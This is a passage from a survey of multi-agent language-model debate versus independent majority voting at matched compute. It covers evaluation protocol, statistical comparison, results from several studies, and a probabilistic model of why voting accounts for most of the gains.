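Temperature has mattered less in these studies. Becker and colleagues ran their Llama debates at 0.6 and the vote at 1.0. When they repeated the vote at 0.6, accuracy changed by no more than 4 points, which is small next to the effect of a strong passage but could still reverse a close result. Ferreira and colleagues spread their debaters' temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0. They ran one set of votes with the same spread and another with every sample at 1.0, and the two sets differed by less than half a point on average.

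Sometimes the temperatures have to differ. *When Debate Helps* uses 0.7 for self-consistency and ordinary debate but 0 for the agents in its proposed system. Identical copies of a model at temperature 0 would normally give the same answer, so a vote among them would be pointless. A researcher can then at least try several temperatures for the vote and choose the best one using questions outside the final test.

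### From responses to a decision

Debaters often quote one another before concluding, so a program that extracts the first answer in a response may credit an agent with a claim it went on to reject. Ferreira and colleagues took the last stated answer instead. Becker and colleagues used one extraction program throughout and counted ambiguous or unreadable answers as wrong. But two of their models could write up to 4,096 tokens per response in debates and only 2,048 as single agents. Unequal limits can lead to different numbers of unreadable answers even when the extraction program is the same.

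The decision rule can matter more than anything else on this list. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) changed only how the group reached its decision. On MuSR, a test that uses long murder mysteries, groups of Llama 3 8B agents averaged 54.8% with voting rules and 28.4% with rules that required agreement. A single model with chain-of-thought prompting scored 29.5%, so the same group could look far better than one model or slightly worse, depending on the rule. On MMLU-Pro, the agreement rules scored higher, at 36.0% compared with 31.1% for voting.

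Changing the decision rule also changed how much compute the groups used. Groups that voted took an average of 3.38 rounds, compared with 1.42 for groups that sought agreement, partly because voting could begin only after the third round. The voting averages exclude approval voting, a rule that let agents support as many answers as they liked. Kaesberg and colleagues left it out. It ended without a decision in 59% of cases because agents tended to approve everything.

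The rules for ties also have to match. In Becker and colleagues' voting debates, a tie led to further discussion, and a debate still tied after the fifth turn counted as wrong. A tied independent vote got no further discussion but returned its first sample, which might be right, so the rules helped each method in a different way. Ferreira and colleagues avoided this by settling every tie in favour of the first readable answer.

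A voting baseline should also choose its answer only by counting votes. Tran and Kiela's "ensemble" collects independent answers, then a judge model reads them and chooses one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi treats this as communication, since one model call takes the output of others as input. An ensemble with a judge is a sensible baseline for essays and other free-form answers, but it doesn't show how well counting alone would have done.

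### How sure is the difference?

Debate and vote should answer the same questions, so that a difficult question counts against both. Suppose that on 100 questions the debate alone is right on 6 and the vote alone on 4, while on the other 90 both are right or both wrong. If $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of questions that only one side gets right, the difference in accuracy and its standard error are

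$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here the debate leads by 2 points with a standard error of 3.2, so the 95% interval is about −4 to +8. If the systems scored 82% and 80%, treating the scores as if they came from different questions would widen the interval to about −9 to +13. With 1,000 questions and the same rates of disagreement, the paired interval would be about 0 to 4, so detecting a two-point effect takes roughly a thousand questions.

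Researchers usually obtain the interval by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recompute the difference. They do this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Becker and colleagues used 10,000 draws. Where they had repeated a run with different random seeds, they first averaged the results for each question, so that three attempts at one question would not count as three separate questions. They also corrected for having tested 72 debate effects, since at the usual 5% threshold chance alone would make three or four look significant.

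### A protocol

1. Write down the number of agents and rounds, the decision rule and the unit of compute before running the test.
2. Run the debate on a few spare questions and record its generations, generated tokens, total tokens and elapsed time. Use these to set the size of the vote.
3. If possible, run one vote with equal generations and another with equal total tokens. If the debate beats both or loses to both, the choice between these units doesn't matter. If it falls between them, the verdict depends on what reading costs.
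4. For each question, draw at random which agents see the misleading passage, and give the same passage to the same share of samples. If the vote has 31 samples and a third should be exposed, use 30 or 33. Test both systems without the passage as well.
5. Use the same model, system prompt, temperature and output limit on both sides. If the debate needs special instructions, run single samples under those instructions too.
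6. Extract answers and break ties in the same way. Count empty, cut-off and unreadable responses for each system, and rerun the affected cases with more room before comparing scores.
7. Subtract the vote's result from the debate's on each question, after averaging over repeated runs. The mean of these differences is the interaction effect. Report it with a bootstrap interval at every level of exposure.
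8. To test robustness, also compute how much accuracy each system loses when the passage is added, and bootstrap the difference between the two losses.

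## Does discussion beat an equal number of independent votes when nobody is misled?

Debating agents mostly do about as well as an independent vote with the same number of responses, or slightly worse, when no agent is given false information. A few studies found debate ahead by about a point. These comparisons measure the effect of discussion without misinformation, which anyone needs to know before interpreting a loss under misinformation.

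### Nine responses against nine

Du and colleagues found that debate beat voting by four points on GSM8K, but they tested 100 problems and used more responses for debate than for the vote. In 2023, Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 1,319 test problems, with the same prompts and a GPT-3.5 model. Three agents gave opening answers, and each round of revision added three more responses.

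| Responses | Independent vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | |
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

The full debate beats a vote over three responses by half a point and loses to a vote over nine by 5.2 points. Its lead over a single answer can be split in the way set out earlier:

$$\underbrace{83.0 - 76.7}_{6.3} = \underbrace{(82.5 - 76.7)}_{5.8} + \underbrace{(88.2 - 82.5)}_{5.7} + \underbrace{(83.0 - 88.2)}_{-5.2}$$

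Going from three responses to nine added 5.7 points when the extra six were independent samples, and half a point when they came from discussion. Even if we treat the two nine-response scores as coming from different questions, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2.1-point gap at six responses is less certain.

Smit, Duckworth and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Should We Be Going MAD?*, that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency and that its results depended heavily on the task and settings. In *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that debates among copies of one model often failed to beat voting at the same budget, and they recommended mixing different models instead.

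### Is it only mathematics?

One benchmark of word problems isn't enough to answer this question. Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks: plain arithmetic, GSM8K, medicine questions from MMLU, formal logic questions from MMLU, commonsense questions, choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, and judging which of two chatbot replies is better. They tried three arrangements, in which agents read all the others' answers, agents read only some of them, or a central agent combined all the answers. Each debate ran for two, three or five rounds.

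The vote counted only the five opening answers, whereas a two-round debate in which everyone revises takes fifteen responses. The vote still had the best average. For Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.769, compared with 0.738 for the best debate and 0.721 for a single agent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.724, 0.699 and 0.620. These results give no sign that discussion helped, even with the additional responses.

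But the averages hide a difference between tasks. This table separates the two mathematical tasks from the other five, using the two-round debate in which every agent reads all the others. (The group averages are calculated from Choi and colleagues' scores.)

| Model and tasks | Vote of five | Debate | Debate minus vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 96.5% | 82.3% | −14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other five | 69.1% | 70.3% | +1.3 |
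| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 88.2% | 80.7% | −7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, other five | 66.1% | 64.7% | −1.4 |

The vote's lead on Qwen comes entirely from mathematics. On plain arithmetic, the majority of opening answers was right 99% of the time, but accuracy was 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after three, compared with 81% for a single agent. Cut-off or unreadable answers might explain such a steep drop on easy sums, so they are worth ruling out before blaming the discussion. Debate was slightly ahead on the other five tasks, but it had three times as many responses. Its lead is also small given that a single Qwen agent's score on formal logic alone varied by about three points from run to run.

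In the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues described earlier, each side had nine responses. These are each side's scores, averaged over 23 models with 100 problems per task, after the researchers corrected for overflowing context windows. The single agent in this study was also asked to double-check its answer.

| Task | Single agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
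| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Mean | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate beat the single agent by 3 to 7 points on every task except arithmetic, where most models were already near 100%. Voting gained about as much. The two methods tied on three tasks, and the vote won by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA (p = 0.011). Unlike with Qwen2.5-7B, the vote did not do best on mathematics.

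The ties are averages over models that differed a good deal. On GSM8K, voting scored higher for 14 models, debate scored higher for 5, and 4 were level, but debate's wins were larger. Mistral-7B scored 55% with debate and 40% with voting. On GSM-Symbolic, which has the same kind of problems with altered wording and numbers, it scored 52% and 29%, so debate's advantage for this model on word problems is probably real. Llama-3.2-3B scored lower with debate than with voting on both tests, by 7 and 12 points.

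Three more of debate's five wins on GSM8K come from the Qwen3.5 models, and these look suspicious. Their nine-sample votes scored 90 to 94%, 2 to 3 points below the same models as single agents. Voting rarely lowers the score of a model that is right more than 90% of the time. Some samples may have run out of tokens, as happened on GPQA Diamond in the same study, in which case the vote's true average on GSM8K would be a little higher.

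Ferreira and colleagues used MMLU-Pro to check whether the questions had been too easy for discussion to matter. Single agents averaged 55.5% on it, while debate scored 60.8% and the vote 62.8%. The Qwen3.5 models again make the average unreliable, since all three scored 8 to 11 points lower by voting than alone, and the 27-billion-parameter version fell from 78% alone to 53% in debate. Together with the near-tie on GPQA Diamond described earlier, these results give no sign that harder questions favour debate.

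Long answers are harder to compare because essays can't be settled by majority vote. Ferreira and colleagues had agents write biographies of 40 computer scientists, then used other models to judge the claims against reference articles. Of the claims that the judges could check, 54.6% were correct for a single agent, 55.6% for three debaters and 64.6% for nine independent writers. The scoring pooled claims from all nine independent drafts but from only three debate drafts, so one bad draft affected the independent score less. Ferreira and colleagues attribute 8 of the 10 points that independent writing gained over a single agent to having several drafts. The nine-point gap between independent writing and debate is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reading other agents' work.

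### Do different models have more to discuss?

Copies of one model tend to miss the same things. Agents built on different models might know different things and so gain more from discussion, which is why Zhang and colleagues recommended mixing them. But a vote can also use several models, so a fair comparison is between discussion and a vote among the same models.

Ferreira and colleagues assembled 80 teams of three different models. They compared each team's three-round debate with a vote over nine samples, three from each member. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, a difference of −1.04 points (95% interval, −1.61 to −0.52). A repeat on a second set of problems gave a difference of −0.93 points. In 320 comparisons, each between one team's debate and its vote on a single task, debate did better in 83, and the median difference was zero.

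The teams did benefit from being mixed. In 19 cases on knowledge questions, a team of weak or middling models beat its best member's score by at least 10 points. In those cases, debate gained an average of 13.5 points over the best member, while voting gained 16.4. Someone running several small models would do well to combine their answers by voting, without having the models debate.

Stronger teams did relatively better at debating. Ferreira and colleagues sorted the models into strong, middle and weak groups by their accuracy when answering alone.

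| Members of the team | Debate | Vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong | 93.7% | 93.2% | +0.44 |
| Three middle | 87.0% | 88.2% | −1.16 |
| One middle, two weak | 80.8% | 83.7% | −2.87 |
| Three weak | 75.6% | 76.7% | −1.13 |

The intervals exclude zero in every row except the last. An advantage of 0.44 points has little practical value, but it shows that the deficit isn't universal.

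Larger mixed teams, with five agents built from four models, also closed the gap, tying with votes over fifteen samples. One version, in which two of the five agents used the weakest model, beat the vote on MMLU by 2.8 points (interval, 0.9 to 4.6). This was the only significant win for debate in 20 comparisons, each of one team type on one task, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

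### Later rounds add responses but little accuracy

A nine-response budget might be unfair to debate if the last few responses add nothing. When Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of rounds for ten mixed teams, almost all of the improvement in accuracy came from the first exchange. Accuracy averaged 84.6% for a vote over the three opening answers, 87.2% after the agents had read each other's answers once, and between 87.0% and 87.5% for three, four and five rounds in total.

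In Choi and colleagues' experiments, longer debates produced worse results. When every agent could read all the others' responses, Qwen's average score fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five, and Llama's fell from 69.3% to 67.6%. Huang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 agents gained nothing from a second round of revision, while three more votes added 2.9 points.

A debate with only one exchange is therefore a better use of compute than a longer one, and the fairest baseline for it is a vote over six samples. In Huang and colleagues' results, the debate scored 2.1 points lower than this vote. A study that runs only long debates may still overstate how badly discussion performs for the compute it uses.

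### Equal thinking, but no vote

Tran and Kiela studied a related question, whether a group beats one agent given the group's whole thinking budget. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and two Gemini 2.5 models on two tests of multi-step questions, MuSiQue and FRAMES. The table below shows averages over all eight combinations of model and test. The last column is for several agents that answered independently, with a judge model picking one answer.

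| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Debate | Independent answers with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, debate led the single agent by 8 points. Tran and Kiela explain that this budget is too small for useful reasoning in either system. The budgets were probably not equal in practice, since the debates with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced far more visible thinking than the single agent. From 500 tokens upward, the single agent had the higher average. Its lead was largest at 1,000 tokens and had shrunk to 0.6 points by 10,000.

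This comparison can't show whether discussion beats voting, because the single agent answered only once. It does rule out one explanation for why debate beat single answers in other studies, which is that dividing the thinking among agents is more efficient.

Debate matched or beat the results in the judge column at every budget, but this is weak evidence that discussion beats voting. A judge's choice isn't a vote, and each agent got only a share of the thinking budget, which hurts most when the budget is small. By 10,000 tokens, debate's lead over the judged answers had vanished.

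Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, was an exception on MuSiQue. Its debates beat the ordinary single agent by 3 to 5 points at every budget from 500 tokens up. The lead shrank to between −0.1 and +3.0 points when Tran and Kiela prompted the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering. The Gemini models also tended to do more actual thinking in debates than as single agents, so extra compute could account for some or all of the remaining lead.

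### Tasks that need more than an answer

In the studies discussed so far, every agent could answer from the question alone. Many agents now search the web, edit code or operate other software, and they learn something from each step. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of groups on six benchmarks that require this kind of interaction. It covered 260 combinations of model, system and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

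The "decentralized" system, in which agents debate as equals, did much better than a single agent on one task and much worse on another.

| Benchmark | Work involved | Single agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.9% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across web pages | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| WorkBench | Routine office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | 49.4% |
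| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 33.2% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to whether agents can divide the work. One agent can read a company's filings while another looks for news about it. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order, so adding agents mostly adds messages to a job that one agent could finish alone.

Averaged over the nine models, debate gained 26 points on financial analysis, far more than on any other task in the table. Most of that gain didn't require the agents to talk. Kim and colleagues' "independent" system, in which the agents never read each other's work, still beat the single agent by 57% in relative terms. Its score was about 55%, which accounts for roughly 20 of the 26 points.

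We can't attribute the other 6 points to discussion either, because the independent system joins the agents' outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote. Across all six benchmarks, it succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 46.6% for a single agent and 47.7% for debate. The 10.7-point gap between debate and the independent system therefore reflects both the lack of discussion and the lack of any sensible way to combine the independent outputs.

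The budgets may also not have matched. Kim and colleagues report that they equalised reasoning tokens at an average of 4,800 per attempt, but they also report 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for the single agent and 23.9 for debate. The two systems had almost equal success rates, so these figures would also have been almost equal if both had used the same number of tokens. The matched budget may not have included the messages between agents, in which case debate used more tokens in total.

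#### What "error amplification" measures

Kim and colleagues' best-known figure is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for debate and 4.4 times for a group with a central coordinator. These "trace-level" figures estimate, from the tokens in the agents' logs, how much extra work results from failures of coordination. They aren't counts of wrong answers, so they don't show that agents make far more mistakes when they don't talk.

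Kim and colleagues define a second measure, at the level of tasks, which is closer to what a user would care about:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{failure rate of the group}}{\text{failure rate of the single agent}}$$

They put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column below shows the ratio calculated from their overall success rates, which is somewhat lower.

| System | Success rate | Trace-level amplification | Failures relative to a single agent |
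|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent, outputs joined | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus debate | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The independent system failed 18% more often than a single agent, not 17 times as often. Its agents don't coordinate, and Kim and colleagues' own classification of errors records no coordination failures for it, so it is odd that it scores highest on a measure of coordination failures. In their statistical model, trace-level amplification had no significant effect on performance once they controlled for each system's other features. The figure of 17.2 is not evidence that discussion filters out errors better than a vote would.

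### Where debate came out ahead

Two studies found that communication beat self-consistency. In one, Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) compared methods at equal compute and found debate 1.3 points ahead of self-consistency. Mixture-of-agents, in which models read a set of answers and write a combined one, was 2.7 points ahead. In both methods, models read each other's work before the final answer, so these results suggest that communication can add to the benefit of voting. The larger gain for mixture-of-agents suggests that merging answers may work better than having each agent revise its own.

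Distinguishing a 1.3-point difference from zero takes about 2,300 questions by the paired calculation given earlier, if one system is right and the other wrong on a tenth of them.

The other result that favours discussion comes from Huang and Caragea's *MADIAVE*, where debate scored 87.91% and a vote scored 86.69%. As explained earlier, that lead probably depends on choosing the number of rounds after seeing the scores. It shrinks to 0.14 points when the debate runs for five rounds, which matches the vote's ten calls.

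### Why do the studies disagree?

The table lists the comparisons between a debate and a counted vote where the number of responses is known. For Choi and colleagues, it shows the debate with the best average.

| Study and task | Models | Responses (debate / vote) | Debate minus vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 9 / 9 | −5.2 |
| Choi and colleagues, seven tasks | Qwen2.5-7B | 15 / 5 | −3.1 |
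| Choi and colleagues, seven tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | 15 / 5 | −2.5 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, four tasks | Mixed teams of three | 9 / 9 | −1.0 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, four tasks | 23 models, each with copies of itself | 9 / 9 | −0.4 |
| Huang and Caragea, product features | GPT-4o | 10 / 10 | +0.1 to +1.2 |

The results disagree partly because extra votes help more in some settings than in others. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, going from three votes to nine added 5.7 points, so discussion needed a large gain to beat voting. A smaller gain is enough where extra votes add little. The unit of compute also matters, because it determines how many votes discussion is compared with. All the rows above count responses, and counting the tokens that models read would give the vote more samples.

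Task type alone does not explain when discussion helps. On CommonsenseQA, under the same procedure, debate beat a vote of five by 2.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and lost by 5.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Discussion may be better suited to inferring product features from a photograph than to these text-only tests, since an agent that overlooked a detail can look again once another agent mentions it. This is a guess, and nobody has tested it against the alternatives.

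The ability of the model seems to matter more. In Ferreira and colleagues' study, teams of strong models slightly beat the vote, while most weaker teams lost to it. On CommonsenseQA, the three models that lost the most by debating, 9 or 10 points each, had 0.6, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Debate looked best with Gemini 2.5 Pro in Tran and Kiela's study, and the favourable result in *MADIAVE* came from GPT-4o. A weak model may be worse at telling which of the answers it reads is right.

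Kim and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because groups in their study stopped helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task. But they compared groups with a single agent, not with a vote. As a model's accuracy approaches 100%, any group's or vote's lead over it must shrink. Debate can therefore lose its advantage over a single agent and still catch up with voting, as happened with Ferreira and colleagues' strong teams at around 93%.

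If ability is the explanation, the existing tests may underestimate the best current models. Ferreira and colleagues' largest model, Llama-4-Scout, has 109 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them at a time, and none of their other models exceeds 35 billion. They say the question remains open for larger models. Choi and colleagues tested models up to Qwen2.5-32B, and voting still accounted for most of the gain with that model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are several generations old. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and other large models from 2025 but included no vote for comparison. None of these studies compares a debate among frontier models from 2025 or 2026 with an equal number of independent votes.

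## Why would voting account for most of the gain?

On ordinary benchmarks, debate has mostly failed to beat a vote among the same number of independent responses. In Choi and colleagues' mathematical model, voting turns a small lean towards the right answer into a much larger one, while discussion changes the agents' beliefs without bringing them closer to the truth on average. The claim about voting is standard probability theory, but the claim about discussion depends on how agents treat what they read, which other researchers have since measured.

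### An agent as a set of weights

Choi and colleagues describe an agent's belief about a question with $K$ possible answers as $K$ positive numbers, $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(K)}$, one weight for each answer. The agent then answers in two steps. It draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities) with those weights, and it picks an answer according to the probabilities it drew. Averaged over the first step, the chance of answer $k$ is its share of the total weight:

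$$\bar\theta_k = \frac{\alpha^{(k)}}{\sum_j \alpha^{(j)}}$$

An agent with a weight of 4 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one is right 80% of the time, and so is an agent with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. But new evidence changes the second agent's chances of giving each answer more, because its total weight is smaller. The weights are meant only to describe how an agent's answers vary, not what happens inside a language model.

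### How a vote enlarges a small lead

Suppose $N$ identical agents answer independently. Number the answers so that 1 is the right one and 2 is the most probable wrong one. The *margin* is the difference between their probabilities, $\Delta = \bar\theta_1 - \bar\theta_2$. Choi and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies when the right answer is the most probable and $N > K/\Delta^2$. The vote is then right with probability at least

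$$1 - e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\, - 1\right)^2},$$

which approaches 1 as the group grows. The right answer doesn't need a probability above one half. If it has 40% and four wrong answers have 15% each, the margin is 0.25 and the theorem applies to groups of more than 80.

Real debates have far fewer agents. Even in the earlier example, where an unexposed agent is right with probability 0.8 on a two-option question, $N$ has to exceed 5.6. For smaller groups, Choi and colleagues prove another bound, which requires each agent to be right with a probability $p_0$ above one half:

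$$1 - \exp\left(-2N\left(p_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

This table compares both bounds with the exact probability for $p_0 = 0.8$.

| Voters | Exact probability | Small-group bound | Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.417 | does not apply |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.802 | 0.072 |
| 25 | 0.9996 | 0.989 | 0.716 |

The bounds are too far below the exact values to predict how much voting will gain on a benchmark, but they explain why it gains, provided the votes are independent and the right answer is the more likely one.

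### Discussion as counting

In the model, an agent that reads a round of answers adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, itself included:

$$\alpha_{i,t} = \alpha_{i,t-1} + c_{i,t}$$

Here $c_{i,t}$ is the list of counts that agent $i$ sees in round $t$. Suppose the agent currently believes in the right answer with probability $p$ and has a total weight of $S$. It reads $n$ answers, whose authors believe in the right answer with an average probability of $\bar p$. It can expect $n\bar p$ of those answers to be right, so its expected new belief is

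$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{Sp + n\bar p}{S + n}.$$

If the agents it reads are on average as likely to be right as it is, then $\bar p = p$ and the expression reduces to $p$. This is Theorem 2. A *martingale* is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game.

Take three identical agents with weights of 4 and 1. After they read one another's opening answers, each holds one of four beliefs.

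| Right answers among the three | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 0.875 |
| 2 | 38.4% | 0.750 |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.625 |
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.500 |

The average new belief is exactly 0.8. The agents become surer of the right answer slightly more than half the time, and the rest of the time they become less sure by enough to cancel the gain.

Theorem 2 concerns the belief of one agent, so the accuracy of the group's vote can still change. All three agents have read the same answers, so their beliefs have moved together. If they vote again, the majority is right with probability 0.884, compared with 0.896 before they talked. With the less firmly held weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the probability falls to 0.851. Accuracy drops because an unlucky first round misleads all the agents at once, and voting can't cancel an error they share. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning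 via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) also notes that debate may change the correlation between agents without raising their expected correctness.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Theorem 2 requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, because they start with the same weights and add the same counts. Agents that read only some of the others may not meet it, as in Choi and colleagues' example of three agents in a line. Each starts with a weight of 1 on the right answer out of a total of 2, and only the agent at one end answers correctly. After one round, their beliefs in the right answer are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The middle agent's belief is above the average of all three, 0.383, so its next expected belief is a little lower. The difference is small here, and Choi and colleagues suspect it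 stays small in short debates.

The model also applies only when there is a fixed list of answers that agents can count. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such list and that a judge scores its quality on a continuous scale, so the theorem doesn't rule out improvement there. Choi and colleagues suggest counting groups of similar texts instead. They found little change in quality scores over three rounds of debate on news summaries, but they used only 30 articles.

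The most doubtful assumption is that every answer counts as equal evidence. People hope that in debate a correct argument will persuade better than a faulty one. If each right answer in the three-agent example added 2 to its weight and each wrong one added 1, the expected belief would rise from 0.8 to 0.841 in one round. If wrong answers added 2 and right ones added 1, it would fall to 0.755.

Among identical agents, giving some answers more weight than others doesn't change the expected belief in the right answer unless the weight correlates with correctness. If agents favour their own answers, or those of one persuasive agent, whether or not they are right, the favoured answers are no more likely to be right than the rest. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that beliefs drift towards the right answer when agents weight answers by a stated confidence that correlates with being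 right. More varied opening answers can raise the group's initial chance of being right but don't change how beliefs move afterwards. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for each agent's private critique of what it reads, and again finds a drift towards the right answer only if the critique favours that answer, which the paper's training method aims to achieve.

#### What moves an agent

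Language models in a debate do more than count their peers' answers. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) took moments where an agent had a disagreeing peer, varied which parts of the peers' messages the agent could read, and measured how the odds shifted from the agent's own answer towards the disagreeing peer's. With Qwen3.5-9B, reading only the peers' final answers multiplied those odds by about 1.8, and reading only their reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. The reasoning usually reveals the answer too, so the second figure isn't the effect of argument alone.

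The apparent author also mattered. When the researchers relabelled a peer's response as the agent's own earlier one, without changing the wording, the odds in its favour rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7 across three models. Describing the peer as having a strong rather than a poor track record on similar questions raised them by a factor of 1.8 to 6.7.

These results contradict equal weighting, but they don't show that right arguments carry more weight than wrong ones. Another finding from the study suggests that agents often don't examine the arguments closely. Batra and colleagues interrupted Qwen agents just after they had read their peers' work and forced them to answer. Of the agents that later changed their answers, 65% already gave the new answer at that point, compared with 22% when agents had reread only their own work. Much of the reasoning an agent writes after reading its peers'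 work may therefore justify a change it has already made.

The number of supporters also matters. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) showed 22 models counterarguments to their answers, sometimes adding that two other agents agreed. On the questions shared by all the models, adding this had a net persuasive effect on 21 of the 22 models.

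#### Is accuracy flat from round to round?

Choi and colleagues tested neutrality by averaging the accuracy of five Qwen2.5-7B agents in each of five rounds. They describe the results as essentially flat, and accuracy changed by about a point or less on four of the seven tasks. But it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K, and from 54.0% to 49.4% on arithmetic.

The series probably also leaves out the largest change. A Qwen agent working alone scored 81% on arithmetic, compared with 54% in round one, which suggests that round one comes after the first exchange. Choi and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens, so cut-off answers may explain part of the drop. In a more direct test, they ran the next round of a formal logic debate five times from the same point. In six of these comparisons with two models, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 points of its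 previous value.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that discussion improved the majority answer. In 6,525 debates on MMLU-Pro questions, each among three copies of a small or medium-sized model, discussion turned 804 wrong majorities into right ones and 251 right majorities into wrong ones. The net gain of 8.5 points is hard to reconcile with discussion being strictly neutral. Some of it could come from unreadable answers, which Batra and colleagues found to be most common in the opening round, where they lower the vote's accuracy. On questions where every answer was readable, Batra and colleagues' debates beat a vote over the opening answers by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, while using four times as many responses.

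A follow-up by Li and colleagues separates the effect of reading peers' responses from the effect of having another try. Some agents revised after seeing only their own previous response. In 12 settings, groups of these agents scored 1.4 to 4.8 points lower than debating groups when a tied vote counted as wrong. When ties earned the average credit of a random choice among the tied answers, they scored between 1.6 points lower and 0.4 points higher. Much of the gain from reading peers' responses therefore came from breaking ties.

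Neutrality is best treated as a rough default, though debate sometimes improves beliefs and sometimes worsens them. Choi and colleagues' theorem shows that debate can improve beliefs only if it tends to favour correct answers, and the strength of that tendency has to be measured for a given model and task.

### Pushing debate towards the right answer

If discussion is neutral by default, a change in the rules might tilt it. Choi and colleagues tried three.

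- *Oracle locking* uses the answer key. Once an agent gives the right answer, it keeps that answer for the rest of the debate.
- In the *Conformist* variant, an agent that agreed with the majority in the previous round keeps its answer, so only dissenters revise.
- In the *Follower* variant, each agent has a 30% chance of adopting the previous majority's answer and otherwise responds afresh.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven tasks for five Qwen2.5-7B agents after five rounds. The vote uses only the opening answers.

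| Method | Agents read all the others | Agents read some of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Conformist | 75.2% | 74.4% |
| Follower | 75.8% | 75.3% |
| Oracle locking | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 76.9% |

Conformist and Follower clearly improved on ordinary debate, but neither reached the vote's average, here or in the shorter debates. This isn't surprising, since both keep the agents close to the majority's existing answer. They recover most of what discussion had lost by making the debate more like a vote. When all agents read one another, nearly all of Conformist's 4.4-point gain comes from arithmetic and GSM8K, the tasks that ordinary debate had hurt most.

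Oracle locking beats the vote, but only because the program has access to the correct answers. An agent that picks the right option once, even by guessing, gets credit for it permanently. A vote would also improve with similar help, such as a program that picks the right answer whenever any sample contains it. The oracle result confirms that debate would work well if right answers persisted and wrong ones didn't, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent can tell which answers are right.

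### What if discussion only averages beliefs?

The counting model also applies to groups with misled members. In the earlier illustration, an unexposed agent is right with probability 0.8 and an exposed one with probability 0.2, so a group with one exposed agent in three has an average belief in the right answer of 0.6. Theorem 2 no longer applies to each agent separately, because no agent's belief equals that average. If every agent's total weight is 5, one round of reading should lower an unexposed agent's expected belief from 0.8 to 0.725 and raise the exposed agent's from 0.2 to 0.35. The expected group average stays at 0.6. Choi and colleagues prove that this average stays constant in mixed groups if all agents read one another and have equal total weights.

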